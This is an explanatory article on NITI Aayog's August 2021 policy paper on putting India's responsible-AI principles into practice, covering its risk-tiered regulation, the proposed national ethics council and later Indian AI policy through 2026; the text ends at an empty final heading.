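# NITI Aayog's "Responsible AI for All", Part 2 (India, August 2021): how the principles were to be put into practice

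## What the paper is and where it came from

*Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI* is a policy paper that NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published in August 2021. It is the second part of the series *Responsible AI for All*, and both parts have the main title *Approach Document for India*. Part 1, published that February, set out seven principles for artificial intelligence (AI), such as safety, equality and privacy. In Part 2, Satish and Syal (2021) recommend steps to make AI systems in India follow these principles. They propose a national advisory council on ethics and technology, rules that grow stricter as the possible harm from a use of AI increases, and measures for government purchasing, training, companies and research bodies.

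### Advice, not law

NITI Aayog's full English name is the National Institution for Transforming India. The cabinet created it on 1 January 2015 to replace the Planning Commission, which dated from 1950. The founding text, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Resolution* (2015), describes a think tank that gives the central and state governments "strategic and technical advice". It lists thirteen objectives, from village-level plans to the monitoring of government programmes, but none gives NITI Aayog the power to make rules, issue licences or impose penalties. Its influence comes from its members. The prime minister chairs it, and the chief ministers of all the states sit on its Governing Council. On its current web page, *Objectives and Features*, NITI Aayog still describes itself as the government's "apex policy think tank". It remains active, and the prime minister was due to meet its newly appointed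 heads on 5 November 2026, according to IANS's *PM Modi to meet new NITI Aayog leadership today* (2026).

A government body uses an approach document to explain how it would handle a subject before anyone drafts a law or a budget, so the paper contains no draft clauses, penalties, timetable or costs. Even where Satish and Syal want an obligation, they leave it to others to create one. They write that the government "may mandate" responsible practices for high-risk uses, and that the principles "may serve as a guide" until proper guidelines exist. These would bind a company or a department only if Parliament legislated, a ministry or regulator used its existing powers, or a government buyer wrote the requirement into a contract. NITI Aayog was not the lead agency on AI by the time the paper came out. A government committee had given that role to the Ministry of Electronics and Information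 Technology (MeitY) in September 2020, as the think tank Observer Research Foundation recounts in *Pivotal regulatory considerations for AIforAll*.

### From the 2018 strategy to the 2021 paper

The series goes back to the 2018–19 budget speech, in which the finance minister told NITI Aayog to set up a national programme on AI. In June 2018, NITI Aayog published the first result, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*. Its slogan, #AIforAll, stood for "inclusive technology leadership", meaning that India would direct AI at social needs in health, farming, education, cities and transport, and other developing countries could then reuse the results. NITI Aayog wrote the strategy as a discussion paper, calling it an "essential pre-read", and deliberately left out implementation plans and costs. The strategy covered ethics briefly, suggesting ethics councils at a set of proposed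 research centres, a data protection framework, and further frameworks for individual sectors.

The strategy's main aim was to get AI into use, and the later papers share it. They treat responsible AI chiefly as a way to win trust and so speed adoption. Satish and Syal argue that a lack of trust has held AI back in various sectors and that well-designed guidelines promote research and innovation. This argument is plausible for a hospital or bank whose customers can go elsewhere. It is weaker for a welfare office, because claimants have no alternative and a system could spread widely even if it wrongly turned away a small number of people with little power to object. Such cases need a second justification for responsible AI, and the papers turn to the Constitution for one.

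Work on the principles began in December 2019 with a workshop organised by the World Economic Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. NITI Aayog's first working document, *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), followed for a consultation with experts from around the world on 21 July 2020 and was open for comment until 20 August. It already contained the seven principles under their final names but had only a few slides on enforcement. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document* called it "a significant statement of intent" and pressed for the next steps in research and policy.

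Much was still undecided in August 2020, when the World Economic Forum's article *Towards Responsible #AIforAll in India* described a choice between existing sectoral regulators (authorities that each oversee one field, such as finance) and a new authority with statutory powers. It was also undecided whether high-level principles would be enough or the state should regulate particular applications. The article called self-certification useful but no substitute for "a more direct approach". Experts in the consultations mostly favoured sorting uses of AI by risk, with a different degree of enforcement for each level.

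The draft of Part 2 came out on 18 November 2020 as a slide presentation, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*. It carries a disclaimer that its content does not necessarily reflect NITI Aayog's views. In *Our Comments on "Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIForAll"*, the legal group SFLC.in objected that the 15 December deadline for comments left less than the 30 days that the government's own policy stipulates. The copy on NITI Aayog's website gives a deadline of 15 January 2021, so the agency evidently allowed more time. Oddly, people were commenting on how to enforce principles that were not yet final.

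The final principles came three months later, in NITI Aayog's *Approach Document for India* (2021), Part 1 of the series. Its foreword mentions 15 months of consultation and a forthcoming second part on the "operationalization of principles", while its introduction still refers to "enforcement mechanisms". The second part appeared in August with "operationalizing" in its title, but an early paragraph still promises "mechanisms for enforcement", and the conclusion refers to principles that can be "operationalised and enforced". The new title is more accurate, because NITI Aayog cannot enforce anything. A third paper, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2022), applied the framework to facial recognition and went out for comment in November 2022.

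### Who worked on it

Rohit Satish and Preeti Syal of NITI Aayog wrote the paper. Satish had also worked on Part 1 with Tanay Mahindru. The World Economic Forum's centre was "knowledge partner" for both parts, and the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldass gave legal input for Part 2. The acknowledgements list Google India, Microsoft, the engineers' association IEEE, the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, and the professors Amit Sethi, Mayank Vatsa and Balaraman Ravindran. Ravindran's team at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras contributed to both parts, according to CeRAI's *Responsible AI policy*.

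The government bodies thanked include MeitY, the departments of science and technology and of biotechnology, the office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, the housing and urban affairs ministry, the Reserve Bank of India and the National Health Authority. So the bodies that would have to carry out much of the advice had at least seen it being developed, as had two large sellers of AI systems. No consumer, labour or civil-rights group appears among those thanked, although NITI Aayog reports that civil society took part in the workshops for Part 1.

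### The seven principles

NITI Aayog derives the principles from the Constitution and the laws made under it. It lists the constitutional provisions and the principles in separate boxes without pairing them, so the right-hand column below matches them by subject.

| Principle | Meaning | Root in the Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | AI works as intended, with safeguards, and people who suffer unexpected harm can get redress and compensation | Article 21, the right to life, which High Courts have read to include healthcare |
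| Equality | AI treats people alike when the circumstances relevant to the decision are alike | Article 14, equality before the law |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | AI does not deny qualified people an opportunity because of who they are, deepen divisions such as caste, or unfairly shut anyone out of services | Articles 15 and 16, against discrimination; Article 38, on reducing inequality |
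| Privacy and security | Data used for training stay private and secure, and only authorised people have access | Article 21, in which the Supreme Court finds a right to privacy |
| Transparency | Developers record how a system works and open it to outside audit as far as possible | Supreme Court rulings on transparent decision-making, which extend to private institutions |
| Accountability | Everyone who designs, develops or deploys a system answers for their actions, assesses its effects and provides a way to complain | The accountability of all state action to individuals and groups |
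| Protection and reinforcement of positive human values | AI promotes positive human values and does not disturb social harmony between communities | No single article; the nearest source is "constitutional morality" |

Under the Indian courts' doctrine of constitutional morality, the Constitution's values override society's prevailing morals when the two conflict, and minorities can rely on those values against a majority. NITI Aayog cites *Navtej Johar*, the 2018 judgment in which the Supreme Court decriminalised consensual gay sex. The doctrine is in tension with the seventh and last principle, and neither part of the series resolves this. A majority may well feel that a minority's claim disturbs social harmony, but the *Navtej Johar* judges protected the minority anyway. If an official invoked the seventh principle to keep a system from serving an unpopular group, that would conflict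 with the doctrine behind the other six.

The principles have no legal force, but most of the constitutional rights behind them do, at least against the state. A welfare department whose software excluded people by caste would have to answer under Article 15 even without the paper. NITI Aayog makes a related point that anti-discrimination law covers decisions made by AI, because the law does not specify how a decision is reached. Many of these duties fall on the state alone, so the principles are much less likely to be backed by enforceable rights against private firms.

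### Risks inside a system and risks to society

The principles are based on a study of what can go wrong with AI, which Part 1 divides into two groups. "System considerations" are direct effects on people who deal with a particular AI system or are subject to its decisions, and they come from how the system was designed or deployed. NITI Aayog examines seven: unreliable performance outside the laboratory, decisions nobody can explain, bias, wrongful exclusion from services, unclear responsibility, privacy, and security. "Societal considerations" are indirect effects of AI's overall use, which also reach people who never deal with an AI system. Part 1 covers two, job losses and malicious psychological profiling.

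Fraud detection in India's public health insurance scheme is an example of the first kind. Patients receive free treatment at approved hospitals, the hospitals claim the money back from the scheme, and an AI system flags suspicious claims. Because a false alarm could deprive a patient of an operation, the National Health Authority, which runs the scheme, does not let a flag stop treatment. The system passes its reasons to a state anti-fraud unit, which investigates. The hospital gets its money once it has resolved the queries, so a wrong flag delays its payment. In the bidding for the contract, the authority reserved 8% of the marks for a system's ability to take in feedback, reduce false alarms and handle errors. It also tied part of the vendor's pay to the proportion of true positives.

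The Cambridge Analytica affair, which broke in 2018, belongs to the second kind. A Facebook app paid users to fill in a psychological survey and collected their profiles and those of their friends. About 270,000 people installed it, but it reached the data of up to 87 million, including 562,455 in India. Political campaigns allegedly then used psychological profiles built from this data to target their messages. Redesigning a single system would not have dealt with the wider effect on elections, nor would it deal with effects on jobs, so such risks call for public policy. Satish and Syal conclude that these risks need continuous monitoring, which is one of their arguments for a standing national council.

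Part 1 covers only "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific problems that would otherwise need an expert in the field, and leaves out artificial general intelligence. This definition fits fraud detection and credit scoring well, but not a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions. A method that starts by identifying a system's purpose is hard to apply to such a model.

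### Why the paper rejects one set of rules

In his introduction, Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, says the approach rests on two concepts. "Calibration" means that the government fits its intervention to a system's use and risk. "Continuous assessment" means that developers and operators apply the principles throughout a system's life, not just in a single check before launch.

A self-assessment guide at the back of Part 1 gives the second idea some substance. It covers defining the problem, data collection, labelling, choice of model, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. First, a team estimates how much harm the system could do in the short and long term. During evaluation it calculates error rates separately for different groups of the population, and after launch it keeps checking whether the system still meets its fairness goals. The two concepts depend on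 each other, since a regulator can only adjust its rules to a risk that somebody has measured, and the risk changes when the data or the surroundings change. NITI Aayog says only that developers and users "may" follow the guide, which is a weakness because those with the most to hide have less reason than others to follow it.

Calibration rules out a single detailed code, which Satish and Syal call "infeasible" because many different organisations develop AI and the danger depends on what a system does and where it operates. The draft gives the example of face recognition, which poses different risks when used to unlock a phone than when used to monitor a street. It adds that enforcement also depends on the sector, because health and finance already have their own regulators. NITI Aayog also notes that regulation has historically lagged behind technology and that nobody yet understands the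 risks of AI well, which makes durable rules hard to write.

The Observer Research Foundation welcomed this as a move away from "command and control" regulation, in which an authority spells out each requirement and punishes breaches, and which would require officials to foresee every use. The reasons are good ones for avoiding a long, uniform rulebook. They are much weaker against a short list of duties common to all systems, such as telling people that a machine made a decision and where they can complain. The seven principles are themselves uniform, and the argument supports varying only how strictly and by what means the state applies them.

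### The plan

Satish and Syal give the government four areas of work. The first is regulation, where it should match scrutiny to risk and let sectoral regulators continue to regulate their own fields for now. The second is policy making, which includes keeping the principles up to date, funding research on responsible AI, opening access to data and tools, and bringing the views of India and other emerging economies into international debate. The third is awareness and capacity building in the public sector, with different training for ministers who decide on systems, officials who buy them and clerks who use them. The fourth is procurement, where they want model documents and, for complex projects, expert committees, a looser arrangement than the ethics committees in the draft. The proposed Council for Ethics and Technology would advise in all four areas.

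A shorter chapter covers companies and research bodies. Companies should put a senior person in charge of responsible AI, train their staff and use open tools to keep costs down. They could also set up internal ethics boards and commission external audits. Universities should teach ethics alongside computer science and widen their review boards so they can examine AI research. The government might ask everyone who applies for its AI research funding to submit a statement of likely impact. Most of this is encouragement, and Satish and Syal recommend compelling companies only when they sell AI to the government or when the use is high-risk.

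## Regulation in proportion to risk

Existing law already governs much of what AI does in India, and Satish and Syal start their advice on regulation there. They cite the Code of Civil Procedure of 1908, which requires a judge to give reasons for the finding on each issue, and a 1976 Supreme Court ruling that administrative authorities must give "sufficiently clear and explicit reasons" for their orders. A tribunal that handed its decisions to software would therefore probably need a system whose results it could explain, even if Parliament never passed a law on AI. Satish and Syal also cite a May 2019 circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which regulates the securities market, on how mutual funds must report the AI systems they offer and use.

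Satish and Syal think some of these rules need additions to cover the particular risks of AI. They also expect clearer rules to help developers. In digital healthcare, for example, they want clarity on patient confidentiality, informed consent, liability, and how far a system's results must be explainable. They recommend matching all such additions to the risk: "the greater the potential for harm, the more stringent the requirements", and the more the state should intervene.

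### From assessment to obligation

Satish and Syal in effect describe a procedure that begins with an assessment of the harm a system could do. The assessors have to look at the whole "sociotechnical system", meaning the software together with the people who design, run and correct it and the place where they use it. An accurate model can still do harm in an office where overworked clerks approve whatever it recommends. The assessors count both direct and indirect effects, and they may use a sandbox, a controlled setting with relaxed rules, to find them. The government then bases its next step on the result.

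| Risk | What the government does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Keeps the regulatory burden small and relies on self-regulation and awareness campaigns | Self-regulation may need supporting structures for accountability, transparency and complaints |
| Unclear | Develops rules through sandboxes and controlled deployments | Somebody closely monitors the impact and the market's reactions |
| High | Considers closer scrutiny and makes responsible practices mandatory | The system could violate fundamental rights, or is highly likely to cause harm or a "negative impact" |

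In a controlled deployment, unlike in a sandbox, real customers use the product, but on a limited scale. In an example from the Observer Research Foundation, India's civil aviation ministry ran experiments and took feedback from industry before settling the rules for deliveries by drones that fly out of their operator's sight. Such trials work best where failures show up quickly and locally. They are much less useful for the indirect harms that Satish and Syal also want counted. For example, a trial in five hospitals cannot show what happens to radiologists' jobs once every hospital has the software.

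The final version treats unclear risks more strictly than the draft did. The draft recommended starting with voluntary self-regulation because nobody fully understood the risks of AI under Indian conditions. For products whose risks are unclear, the final version proposes a monitored trial, or sandbox. But developers have no duty to enter one, and Satish and Syal do not name the results that would move a product up or down a tier. The approach is also somewhat circular, because the sandbox is meant to measure risk, but someone, perhaps the developer, the buyer or a regulator, has to guess the risk before a product is sent there.

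Sectoral regulators continue to oversee AI in their own fields "for the time being". Satish and Syal argue that this avoids conflicting guidelines and keeps compliance costs down. Until guidelines exist, developers can consult experts from other disciplines. New legislation may follow as uses in regulated or high-risk areas mature. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from practice, but by the time a use is mature, agencies have signed contracts and built routines around it, which makes a strict law more expensive.

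The paper is inconsistent about what makes a risk high. The recommendation bases risk on the potential for harm, but in his introduction Amitabh Kant writes of the likelihood of harm. A system that almost never fails but kills people when it does could rank high on the first measure and low on the second. The condition for the high tier mixes the two and sets no minimum severity for a "negative impact", so read literally it would cover a music app that regularly annoys its listeners.

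### Three uses put through the procedure

Satish and Syal do not work through any cases, so the three below are only illustrations. The phone example comes from the draft, while the health sandbox and predictive policing appear in the paper.

When a phone unlocks by recognising its owner's face, the whole system includes the passcode that works if the camera fails and anyone who might hold the phone up to the owner's face. The likely harms are lockouts and the occasional relative who looks similar enough to get in. The risk is low, so the manufacturer regulates itself and gives customers somewhere to complain, which is sensible. Yet a face is personal data and privacy is a fundamental right, so the phone has some potential to violate a fundamental right, which is literally the condition for the high tier. NITI Aayog cannot have intended this, because it used the phone as the mild case in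 contrast to surveillance. The reader has to decide how much potential for a violation puts a system in the high tier, because that threshold is missing. The appropriate regulation would also change if a bank accepted the same face check for payments, since a mistake could then empty an account and the Reserve Bank of India would be involved.

A program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays is harder to classify by risk. If it did well in the laboratory but nobody knows how it performs with the old machines of a district hospital, the risk is unclear and the program belongs in a sandbox. The paper identifies one that the National Digital Health Mission, the government's programme for digital health services, had already created to test products in a contained environment and evaluate the reactions of consumers and the market. It also notes that the mission's strategy made the mission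 responsible for writing guidelines on the reliability of AI.

It does not settle how many missed infections are acceptable, who compensates a patient for a wrong result during the trial, or when the trial ends. Consumer reactions will not help with the first question, because a patient whose infection the program missed goes home reassured. NITI Aayog's draft listed three health authorities, including the Drug Controller General and the National Medical Commission, but neither document specifies which would decide. The Supreme Court has also read the right to life to include healthcare, so the program could count as high-risk from the start. Satish and Syal give no rule for a use that fits two tiers.

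Predictive policing means forecasting where crimes will happen or who will commit them. It clearly belongs in the high tier, because people can lose their liberty over a wrong forecast, and a biased one can single out a caste or a religion. The government should therefore scrutinise it and impose responsible practices. The procedure is of little help beyond that, because the police have no sectoral regulator comparable to the Reserve Bank and the Constitution assigns policing to the states. A controlled deployment is also a poor test, because residents of the trial district cannot decline to take part, and the forecasts may look accurate only because officers record more crime wherever the software sends them.

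Satish and Syal mention predictive policing once, as an example of where legislation may be needed. They argue that the output of such algorithms does not count as electronic evidence under the Indian Evidence Act, so Parliament might have to amend the Act or write a separate law. (Parliament has since replaced the Act, with effect from July 2024.) The Observer Research Foundation takes them to mean that legislation is needed because the practice threatens fundamental rights, but their argument concerns only what a court may admit and leaves open whether the police should use the software at all. The procedure also has no tier for forbidden uses, so an official who worked through it could not conclude that a use should be forbidden.

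### The German original and other models

The core rule comes almost word for word from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that delivered its opinion to the federal government in October 2019. Satish and Syal credit the Commission in an appendix and also took from it the idea of assessing the whole sociotechnical system. In the German opinion, however, the rule comes with a five-level pyramid.

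Systems at the bottom of the pyramid have negligible potential for harm and need no special measures. On the next level, operators have duties such as publishing a risk assessment, and authorities can check the systems afterwards. Systems with significant potential for harm may need approval before use, and supervisors may continuously monitor those with serious potential through a live connection. The Commission would ban systems at the top, whose potential for harm is untenable, wholly or in part. The appendix to the Indian paper reproduces the pyramid, but the recommendations leave it out, so India adopted the principle that duties should rise with potential harm without adopting the levels at which they rise.

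Satish and Syal also describe the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for a regulation on AI, which became law in 2024. The proposal sorts AI systems into three risk classes: unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. A system's class depends on its intended purpose and on how severe and probable the harm is. The provider of a high-risk system has it assessed against fixed requirements, registers it in an EU database if it is a stand-alone system, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The provider repeats the assessment after a substantial change. The proposal also lists high-risk uses, including police software that assesses how likely a person is to offend, so a European company could look up its product in 2021 and get at least a provisional classification.

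Australia's ethics framework, also in the appendix, offers a simpler tool. The assessor rates how likely a harm is and how severe its consequences would be, and a table combines the two ratings. Assessors still use judgement and may rate the same harm differently, but they have to state their ratings. The method also distinguishes rare, severe harms from frequent, minor ones, which the Indian wording does not.

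The paper contains a graded scale for one sector. The World Economic Forum, a partner in the project, had developed a framework that sorts health chatbots into four types, based on how severe the patient's condition is and how much the chatbot's information matters to the decision about care. Satish and Syal present the framework as an example of a useful toolkit but do not draw on it for their own tiers.

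### The missing scale

In the draft, NITI Aayog described high-risk uses as those that could cause "significant harm to individuals" and asked the public for a framework to identify them. It also suggested that companies could show compliance through their own declaration or an independent audit, depending on the level of risk. The final paper has no such framework and no longer links the type of check to the level of risk. Satish and Syal leave it to the proposed Council for Ethics and Technology to identify high-risk uses, in consultation with sectoral authorities. Elsewhere they list "identifying high risk use cases" among possible topics for legal research, so they evidently regarded the question as open.

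The Observer Research Foundation considers this a basic defect, because an approach that responds to the level of risk needs benchmarks for the levels. Without them, it says, "the proposal is incomplete". It notes that the EU had published a scale, while NITI Aayog offered neither a scale nor a matrix with scores for likelihood and consequence. It also objects that the paper does not say how systems already in use would be brought into compliance. By then, schools in Delhi and Tamil Nadu were using facial recognition to take attendance, despite the risk to children's privacy and the technology's limited accuracy with young faces. Satish and Syal note that existing law covers many risks, but they do not explain how, or by when, the operator of such a system would check it against that law or the principles.

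The best reply available to Satish and Syal is that risk depends on context and that regulators know their own sectors. A central list drawn up in 2021 would have become outdated, and the Reserve Bank understands the dangers of automated lending better than a general AI authority would. This is a good argument against a fixed national list of uses, but it does not justify leaving out common criteria, such as how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, and whether they can refuse the system or reverse its decision. Each regulator could apply such criteria in its own way, as the health chatbot framework does for medicine. The reply also fails for policing and schools, which have no comparable regulator, and for systems already in use, because the people who run them know the context and still have no instructions.

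### Risk in Indian policy from 2022 to 2025

Satish and Syal had counted on the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 for a data protection authority and an AI sandbox. In the sandbox, companies could have tested new technology with relief from some data protection duties for up to three years. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, after a parliamentary committee had proposed 81 amendments. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed a year later, contains no AI sandbox. The government issued the rules under the Act in November 2025 and is phasing them in until May 2027, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law & Policy 2026*.

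The Act grades duties by risk, but it classifies organisations rather than uses. The government can designate an organisation as a "significant data fiduciary" based on factors including the volume and sensitivity of the personal data it handles and the risk to people's rights. Such an organisation must carry out impact assessments and appoint an independent auditor, and under the rules it must check that its algorithmic software is unlikely to endanger those rights. This is closer to a legal risk test than anything in the 2021 paper, but it applies only where personal data are involved.

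In finance, the sectoral route worked much as Satish and Syal had hoped. A committee of the Reserve Bank published a framework for responsible AI in August 2025, with seven principles and 26 recommendations. It proposed a sandbox for AI in finance, and audits whose depth would depend on a risk classification approved by each institution's board. A bank's directors would thus decide which of its systems are high-risk. They know the systems well but have an interest in rating them low-risk, so the supervisor would need to examine the classification as well as the audits. The framework was a committee's advice and did not itself bind any bank.

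MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* followed on 5 November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran, one of the professors who had contributed to the 2021 paper, chaired the committee that drafted them. The committee adapted its seven principles from the Reserve Bank's framework and sorted risks into six kinds: malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control, and threats to national security. Companies can use this list to identify risks, but not to judge how much harm is too much. The committee recommended that India develop its own risk assessment framework from evidence of actual harm, so the scale for judging risk still had to be developed four years after the 2021 paper.

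The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, and preferred voluntary measures, existing statutes and targeted amendments. Aryan reported in the newspaper *Business Standard* that when the committee submitted its report, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said that if innovation comes first, "regulation is not the priority today", though the government would legislate if the need arose. In December he repeated that the ministry would avoid new AI rules unless they were absolutely necessary, according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025).

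### The turn towards an AI law

The existing-law approach produced results in early 2026. In February the government amended its rules for online platforms to define AI-generated content, and required platforms to remove such material within three hours once a court or competent authority had flagged it. The courts also extended older doctrines to cover AI. On 21 April the Delhi High Court barred the use of AI tools and deepfakes to exploit the name, face and voice of the film star Allu Arjun. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a column from an association of privacy professionals, treats such rulings as a sign that judges are growing comfortable with handling AI harms under existing law. These successes mostly concern faked content, where the victim can see the harm, whereas a person wrongly refused a loan by a scoring system may never learn that there was anything to challenge.

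By June the government was changing its approach and planning a risk framework and a law for AI companies, possibly with a bill in Parliament that year, Anshu (2026) reported in the Hindi edition of *Business Standard*. The framework was needed partly to give the central government legal power to hold somebody accountable when an AI tool or service broke the rules. This would combine the two things the 2021 paper lacked, a way to grade risk and an authority that can act on the grade.

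Krishnan confirmed the change on 3 July. He said existing provisions had been adequate so far, but "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). He said the ministry could prepare a draft, but he would not say when a law might come out. Six days later he announced that consultations and drafting would begin, which IAPP contrasted with the position of the previous December. He still used the vocabulary of 2021, saying in an interview that India needed a "well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation (summarised in IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). He also said that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to certain of the most advanced ("frontier") models.

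On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and IT, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. The paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). Such a framework would combine legal rules with technical measures, because Vaishnaw thinks legislation alone cannot govern AI. He wanted the paper to concentrate on safety and expected industry to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he went further, saying the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

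The paper did not appear that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to these developments, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. They point to a problem that better tiers alone would not solve. Satish and Syal grade uses of AI, but some dangers of an advanced general-purpose model, such as an ability to break into computer systems, exist before anyone has chosen a use for it. A law based only on the 2021 rule would cover the bank or hospital that uses such a model, but could easily miss the company that built it.

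## The proposed national council and its work on standards

Satish and Syal proposed the Council for Ethics and Technology because Indian authorities were already dealing with AI separately. The securities regulator SEBI, the Indian Council of Medical Research and the National Digital Health Mission each had initiatives on ethics and technology. Telangana had a committee to develop AI guidelines, and Tamil Nadu had a policy with a scorecard for judging systems before launch. In its draft, NITI Aayog warned of duplicated work and inconsistent policies, especially for uses that cross sectors. For example, an app that sells health insurance based on medical records could come under both the insurance regulator and the health authorities. Satish and Syal added that companies could exploit gaps in certain states' policies.

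Nobody was responsible for keeping the seven principles current either. Satish and Syal expect the principles to need revision as uses of AI multiply, and they list the environmental cost of training models, effects on trade, and security as emerging concerns. They therefore call for a "custodian" to monitor the field, update the principles and find ways to put them into practice.

### Who would sit on it

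The Council would be a purely advisory body, independent of the ministries, and would cover all digital technology. Satish and Syal chose this broad scope because AI works alongside other technologies that have their own risks. For instance, sensor networks that trigger disaster warnings have to be reliable, and virtual-reality headsets can track their wearers' location.

The paper lists ten kinds of member: experts in computer science and AI, law, the relevant sectors, the humanities and social sciences, the environment, national security and cybersecurity, plus representatives of civil society, industry and standards bodies. The Council could bring in others when needed and form sub-groups for particular technologies and sectors. The final list adds the experts in the environment, national security and cybersecurity, and drops the draft's provision for government support in dealing with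 ministries and departments. Neither version reserves a seat for a state government or a sectoral regulator, although the Council was meant to align their policies.

Satish and Syal cite two foreign models. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came under the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and had an independent board of experts. Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data came under the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and its eleven members included international leaders in AI, advocates of social and consumer interests, and heads of local companies. Satish and Syal name no parent body for the Indian Council, which makes it more independent on paper but also means that no ministry had the job of setting it up.

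### What it would do

In the draft, NITI Aayog called the Council an "oversight body" and gave it seven roles. It would update the principles, research responsible AI, use standards and guidelines to clarify what counts as responsible behaviour, widen access to tools, raise awareness, coordinate the sectoral regulators, and represent India and other emerging economies in international discussions. Although described as an oversight body, the Council would only advise, because NITI Aayog thought existing regulators were best placed to enforce rules.

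The final paper assigns several of these roles to "the Government", with support from the Council, which leaves some duties vague. Satish and Syal promise to name, later in the chapter, a mechanism for updating the principles, but they don't mention this task when they describe the Council, so the reader has to infer that the Council is responsible for it. They also weaken the Council's international role. The government would now arrange the dialogue with other countries, and the Council's research "may inform" the global debate.

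The Council's other tasks are clearer. Besides identifying high-risk uses, it would monitor regulators' policies for inconsistencies and help ministries draft legislation. It would write template purchasing documents and ethics review procedures for ministries, states and companies to adapt. It would also prepare a training programme with MeitY, NITI Aayog and the government's personnel department. Its expertise could help the government work out how to measure the effects of AI research.

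The Council would write guidelines for the states on the membership and mandate of their own AI committees, using the experience of states that had started early. Satish and Syal describe this as "cooperative federalism". They want each state to act according to its needs and its experience with AI, but they also want policies consistent enough for a product to spread across the country. These aims conflict whenever a state wants stricter rules than its neighbours, and the paper has no procedure for such a case. The chief ministers could have discussed such conflicts in NITI Aayog's Governing Council, but Satish and Syal do not connect that body to the proposed Council.

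### Standards: borrowing and writing

A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on. Companies generally follow it voluntarily, unless a law or contract requires it. Satish and Syal favour standards because experts maintain them through a transparent process, industry can take part, and the standards can change with the technology. India should use international standards where it shares their goals, and base its other standards and benchmarks mainly on its own social, economic, political and cultural conditions.

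One of the paper's examples is FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data that the National Digital Health Mission proposed to use. It lets the computers of different hospitals and laboratories read one another's records. Hospitals in every country need this, so India would gain little by inventing its own format. But FHIR covers only data exchange, so a hospital could follow it fully and still use an unreliable diagnostic program.

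The other example, IEEE P2089, is a framework for designing digital services for children. India shares the goal of protecting children, but its conditions may differ. A safeguard that assumes each child has a phone and an account will not work well in a family that shares one handset. India could then adopt the standard and add to it. The draft includes this option, but the final paper does not.

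The case for Indian standards is strongest for fairness. A foreign test for racial bias would not reveal discrimination by caste. Satish and Syal also point out that India lacks reliable proxies (other data from which a tester could infer a person's group) for checking whether a model is fair. The government holds data from across society but publishes them only as summary statistics. An Indian fairness standard would therefore have to specify which groups to compare and where a tester could lawfully get the data.

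The draft was more definite about procedure than the final paper. The oversight body would choose standards for priority uses together with regulators and experts. It would ratify international standards in consultation with the responsible ministry or regulator, and create or adapt others with the Bureau of Indian Standards. The government could then make these standards mandatory for public purchases. NITI Aayog listed candidates, including an international standard for measuring how well machine-learning systems classify things and IEEE projects on the data of schoolchildren and employees. In the final paper, the Council only works with standards agencies to identify standards that suit India, and Satish and Syal do not specify which would become binding.

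Some of this work has gone ahead without the Council. In 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the telecommunications department, published a standard for testing AI systems for bias and rating their fairness. There was still no common set of standards in November 2025, when the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) listed publishing one as a medium-term task. The guidelines name the Bureau and the Centre among the bodies that would help put them into practice.

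### An adviser that others had to wait for

Satish and Syal kept the Council advisory so that it would not become "just another layer of unnecessary supervision hampering innovation". This is sensible for enforcement, because the Reserve Bank can already inspect banks and a second inspector would add cost and confusion. The argument is weaker for coordination. Satish and Syal expect the Council to "prevent the enactment" of inconsistent policies, which an adviser cannot do. If the insurance regulator let companies set premiums with data that the health authorities wanted to keep confidential, the Council could publish a paper on the conflict, but both rules would stay in force until one side changed its rule.

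Much of the plan also depended on the Council's work. Until high-risk uses were identified, the government could not make responsible practices mandatory for them, and without the Council, state committees would have no common guidelines. Yet the paper sets no budget, appointment procedure or starting date for the Council. The draft called for "dedicated resources" for each part of the mandate, but the final paper omits this. Satish and Syal could easily have reduced the dependence on the Council, for example by asking each regulator to publish its own list of high-risk uses to apply until the Council met.

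The Observer Research Foundation criticised the lack of membership criteria, which it considered important for transparency and accountability. The ten categories set out the expertise the Council needs, but not who appoints its members, how many come from each group, or whether a company that sells AI systems may help decide which systems are high-risk. In the draft, NITI Aayog wanted the ethics committees for government purchases to be free of conflicts of interest, but neither version applies this rule to the Council.

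The Foundation had in mind the four committees on AI policy that MeitY set up in 2018. None included legal experts or social scientists, although one committee dealt with legal and ethical issues among other subjects. The Foundation argues that their absence matters because "fairness" has many definitions, and technical approaches often miss social structures and differences in power. The Council's list of members would have corrected the omission if whoever made the appointments filled every category.

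### NITI Aayog, MeitY and the fate of the Council

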